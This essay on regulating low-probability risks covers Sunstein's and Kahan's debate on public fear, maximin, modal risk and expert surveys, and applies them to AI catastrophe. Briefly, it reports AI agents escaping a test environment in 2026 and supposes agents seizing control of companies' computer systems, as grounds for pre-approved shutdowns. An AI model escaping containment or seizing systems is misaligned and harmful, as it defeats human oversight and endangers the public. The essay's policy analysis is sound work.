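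In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) reviewed Sunstein's proposal to give authority to experts insulated from politics. Sunstein's main reply was that officials should respect people's values but may ignore their factual errors. He added that when people's cultural commitments shape their factual beliefs, this is largely a limit on their reasoning. Kahan and Slovic (2006) responded in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that nobody genuinely committed to democracy can simply dismiss the public's perceptions in this way. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*, which looks back on the debate, describes Sunstein's view of the psychology as now orthodox, but that does not settle how much say the public should have.

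Officials could sometimes separate values from errors by asking people whether they would drop their objection if the danger were a thousand times less likely. Someone who would then accept a waste dump is worried about the danger and deserves accurate figures. Someone who would still refuse, because the company profits while the town gets the waste, is objecting to unfairness, which risk figures can't address.

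### What fear itself costs

Sunstein does not think governments should ignore groundless fear. Fear is unpleasant, and it can do wider damage if people stop flying or opening their mail. Someone who is terrified of flying and can't overcome it may be right to stay at home, even if the terror is irrational. Governments can face a similar choice.

Suppose a town of 50,000 people has a trace of arsenic in its water, too little to matter, and removing it would cost $500,000. If half the residents are worried, and each would gain $30 worth of relief, the benefit is $750,000 even if removing the arsenic prevents no cancers. Sunstein would try informing residents first, since that might cost less. But he notes that discussing a tiny risk can make people more worried, even when most of the discussion is reassuring, so he suggests that changing the subject may work better. Regulation can also increase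 worry, because people may take it as a sign that there was something to fear.

Counting relief from fear as a benefit gives campaigners an incentive to frighten more people, since doing so strengthens the case for the rule they want. Sunstein limits this problem by reserving measures justified by relief for cases where information has failed and the remedy is cheap, but he still allows fear some of the influence he wanted to remove.

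### When nobody knows the odds

The claim that different probabilities deserve different responses is useful only if people have probabilities to compare. Sunstein accepts that when they don't, it can be reasonable to consider only the worst outcomes. This is the minimax rule from the drug experiments, which philosophers usually call maximin. If society would lose 10 units under a ban whatever happens, and might lose either nothing or 1,000 without one, the ban is the maximin choice.

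Maximin also recommends the ban if the cost is 999. The economist John Harsanyi made this objection in 1975 with the example of a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash, so maximin requires the dull job. The example is slightly unfair because everyone knows that crashes are rare, but it shows how much a person gives up by considering only the worst case.

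Sunstein later developed a more careful version, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. In its modest form, regulators count the full expected harm of a catastrophe even when it is very unlikely. In stronger forms, they also pay extra for safety, much as homeowners pay more for insurance than their expected losses, and may try to eliminate the worst outcome when they cannot assign it a probability. They should still consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create.

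Critics doubt that a principle like this can guide anyone when both action and inaction might end badly. Sunstein himself makes this complaint about ordinary versions of the precautionary principle. Genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems, but restricting them might sacrifice gains to health and the environment, so a rule against taking risks forbids both allowing and restricting them. The philosopher Neil Manson compares arguments from mere possibility to Pascal's wager, since someone can always imagine a catastrophe that the precaution itself would cause.

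Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, defends maximin under narrower conditions. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. He also considers only realistic threats. This excludes Manson's fanciful catastrophes, but deciding which threats are realistic requires at least a rough judgement of probability. Advanced AI may not meet the condition about gains, because many people care a lot about the medical treatments it might produce.

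### How easily could it happen?

Ware follows the philosopher Duncan Pritchard in questioning whether probability measures risk at all. On their modal account, a risk is greater when the harm is "closer", meaning that less about the world would have to change for it to occur.

Pritchard imagines two bombs that each have a 1-in-14-million chance of exploding. One goes off if a particular set of numbers comes up in the next national lottery draw. The other goes off only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. The first bomb seems more dangerous because only a few lottery balls would have to fall differently to set it off.

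People may react this way just because they don't believe the odds. Winning a race by ten furlongs, well over a mile, is so unusual that most readers would put the chance of all three events far below 1 in 14 million. If so, the lottery bomb seems riskier to them because they think it is more likely to explode, and the example is no reason to abandon probability.

Ware applies the modal account to court cases, where it has more appeal. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 spectators at a match climbed the fence without paying, and a court convicts one spectator on that evidence alone. The chance of a wrongful conviction is only 1 percent, but the court could very easily have picked one of the ten who paid. Most people would call this an unacceptably risky way to convict anyone.

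In public safety, though, a government that knew the odds but followed closeness instead would save fewer lives. If the second bomb had a 1 in 7 million chance of going off and the government could disarm only one, it should disarm the second, however strange the events that would set it off. Closeness is more useful when nobody knows the odds, because it leads people to ask what would have to go wrong. Engineers can often tell whether one failure would cause a disaster or several separate safeguards would have to fail. After the break-ins of July 2026, the escape of AI agents from a test environment can't be called a remote possibility. Experts dispute how much more would have to change before such agents gained lasting control.

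### One person and 200 million

Ignoring a tiny risk can be sensible for one person and a mistake for a government. Sunstein gives the example of a risk of 1 in 500,000. An individual may do well to treat it as zero, but if 200 million people face it, the expected number of cases is 400.

The cost of protection also grows with the population, so the size of that number does not show whether protection is worthwhile. If a life is worth $10 million, a round figure close to those American agencies use, removing a 1-in-500,000 chance of death is worth $20 per person, or $4 billion for 200 million people. But investigating the risk costs less per person when a government does it once for everybody. A person could easily spend more than $20 worth of time learning about the risk, while a government may find a remedy that costs $2 per person.

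A rule of ignoring tiny risks also fails when someone applies it to many of them without keeping rough track of the total. Five thousand separate risks of 1 in 500,000 add up to about 1 in 100, so a person who ignored each one would have ignored a danger as likely as a flood in a high-risk zone.

An AI catastrophe also differs from Sunstein's example in how its deaths are distributed over time. If 200 million people each face a separate 1-in-500,000 chance of death every year, between about 360 and 440 will die in most years, and officials can see whether the numbers are rising. If there is instead a 1-in-500,000 chance each year that all of them die together, the expected number of deaths is the same, but in almost every year nobody dies, so a government that sets its priorities by counting past deaths would never notice the risk.

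### Is AI catastrophe a low-probability risk?

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts on AI risk debated with superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting shorter-range questions. The table gives median answers.

| Group | Outcome | Median probability |
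|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% |
| AI-risk experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The AI researchers disagreed more than the medians show. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them put the chance at 10 percent or more. Some of the spread comes from differences in the questions, since "severe disempowerment" covers more than extinction. The researchers also gave a higher median for disaster caused by loss of control than for disaster caused by AI in general, even though the general category includes loss of control. This suggests that many of them did not have a settled number in mind. Only about 15 percent of those invited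 took part. Opinion may also have changed since the studies, both of which came before the break-ins of 2026.

Given these figures, there is no agreed probability for the public to neglect. A worried person who estimates 10 percent and an unworried person who estimates 0.1 percent can both find informed people who share their estimate. To show that either is neglecting probability, a critic would have to show that the person's response hardly changes when their own estimate does.

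Experts disagree even about whether the probability is low. The superforecasters' figure, the smallest in the table, is about 1 in 260. That is nearly four times the one-in-a-thousand risk that the Supreme Court thought a regulator might well call significant. But regulators usually base estimates for toxic chemicals on animal tests or medical records, while the AI figures are opinions about an event with no record to draw on. Being good at forecasting next year's elections may not help much in estimating its probability.

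Disagreement about the odds does not always matter to the decision. Suppose a $1 billion programme would cut by a tenth the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans. At $10 million a life, the programme is worth its cost if the chance without it is above about 1 in 340,000, so everyone in the table should support it. If the programme would cut the chance by only 1 part in 100,000, the catastrophe would have to be about 3 percent likely to justify the cost, and the superforecasters should object. How much a measure would reduce the risk can therefore matter more than which expert is right about the danger.

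### Asking for approval in advance

If the public ignores a danger beforehand and dreads it afterwards, a government will find it hardest to get emergency measures approved while there is still time to examine them. After a frightening event, it may get approval for almost anything. Kahan quotes James Madison's warning that people stirred by passion may call for measures they will later be the first to regret. A complete AI takeover might leave no chance to respond afterwards, so any measure would have to follow a smaller warning or already be in place.

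Sunstein's argument supports asking the public early, because people who are not frightened can compare costs and benefits more carefully. But people who have never thought about a danger are calm without having weighed it. Sunstein allows democratic governments to use vivid images to draw attention to serious dangers that people neglect. Using such images here would get people to consider the plan by frightening them, which would undo the advantage of asking early.

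Governments could instead ask voters to approve a response that would take effect only if the catastrophe happened. One voter might put the yearly chance that AI agents seize control of several companies' computer systems at 1 in 1,000, and another at 1 in 20. Both could agree that if it happened, shutting down the affected data centres would be worth the $20 billion cost. The first voter would expect the policy to cost an average of $20 million a year and the second $1 billion, but they don't have to settle their disagreement, because nobody pays unless the event occurs.

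They do have to agree on how reliable the trigger is. If a real emergency sets it off once in 1,000 years on average and a false alarm once in 50, about 20 of every 21 shutdowns will be unnecessary. If each shutdown costs $20 billion, the one in a real emergency would have to prevent at least $420 billion of damage to justify them all. The voter who thinks the trigger will never go off has little reason to check any of this, so that voter's approval is easy to get but is weak evidence that the plan is sound.

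People may also care more about who holds the power than about the odds of anyone using it. Someone who objects to letting a president shut down private computers may object just as strongly whether the chance of an emergency is 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000. If Kahan is right, this objection is a judgement about what kind of government to have, and more information about AI risk won't resolve it. The question put to the public should therefore include who could declare an emergency, for how long, and who could end it.

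An expiry date would help with measures that a government adopts during a scare, because the legislature would have to decide again whether to keep them after the fear has faded. But fading fear does not prove that a measure was unnecessary, and a legislature could let a useful safeguard lapse, as households do with flood insurance.
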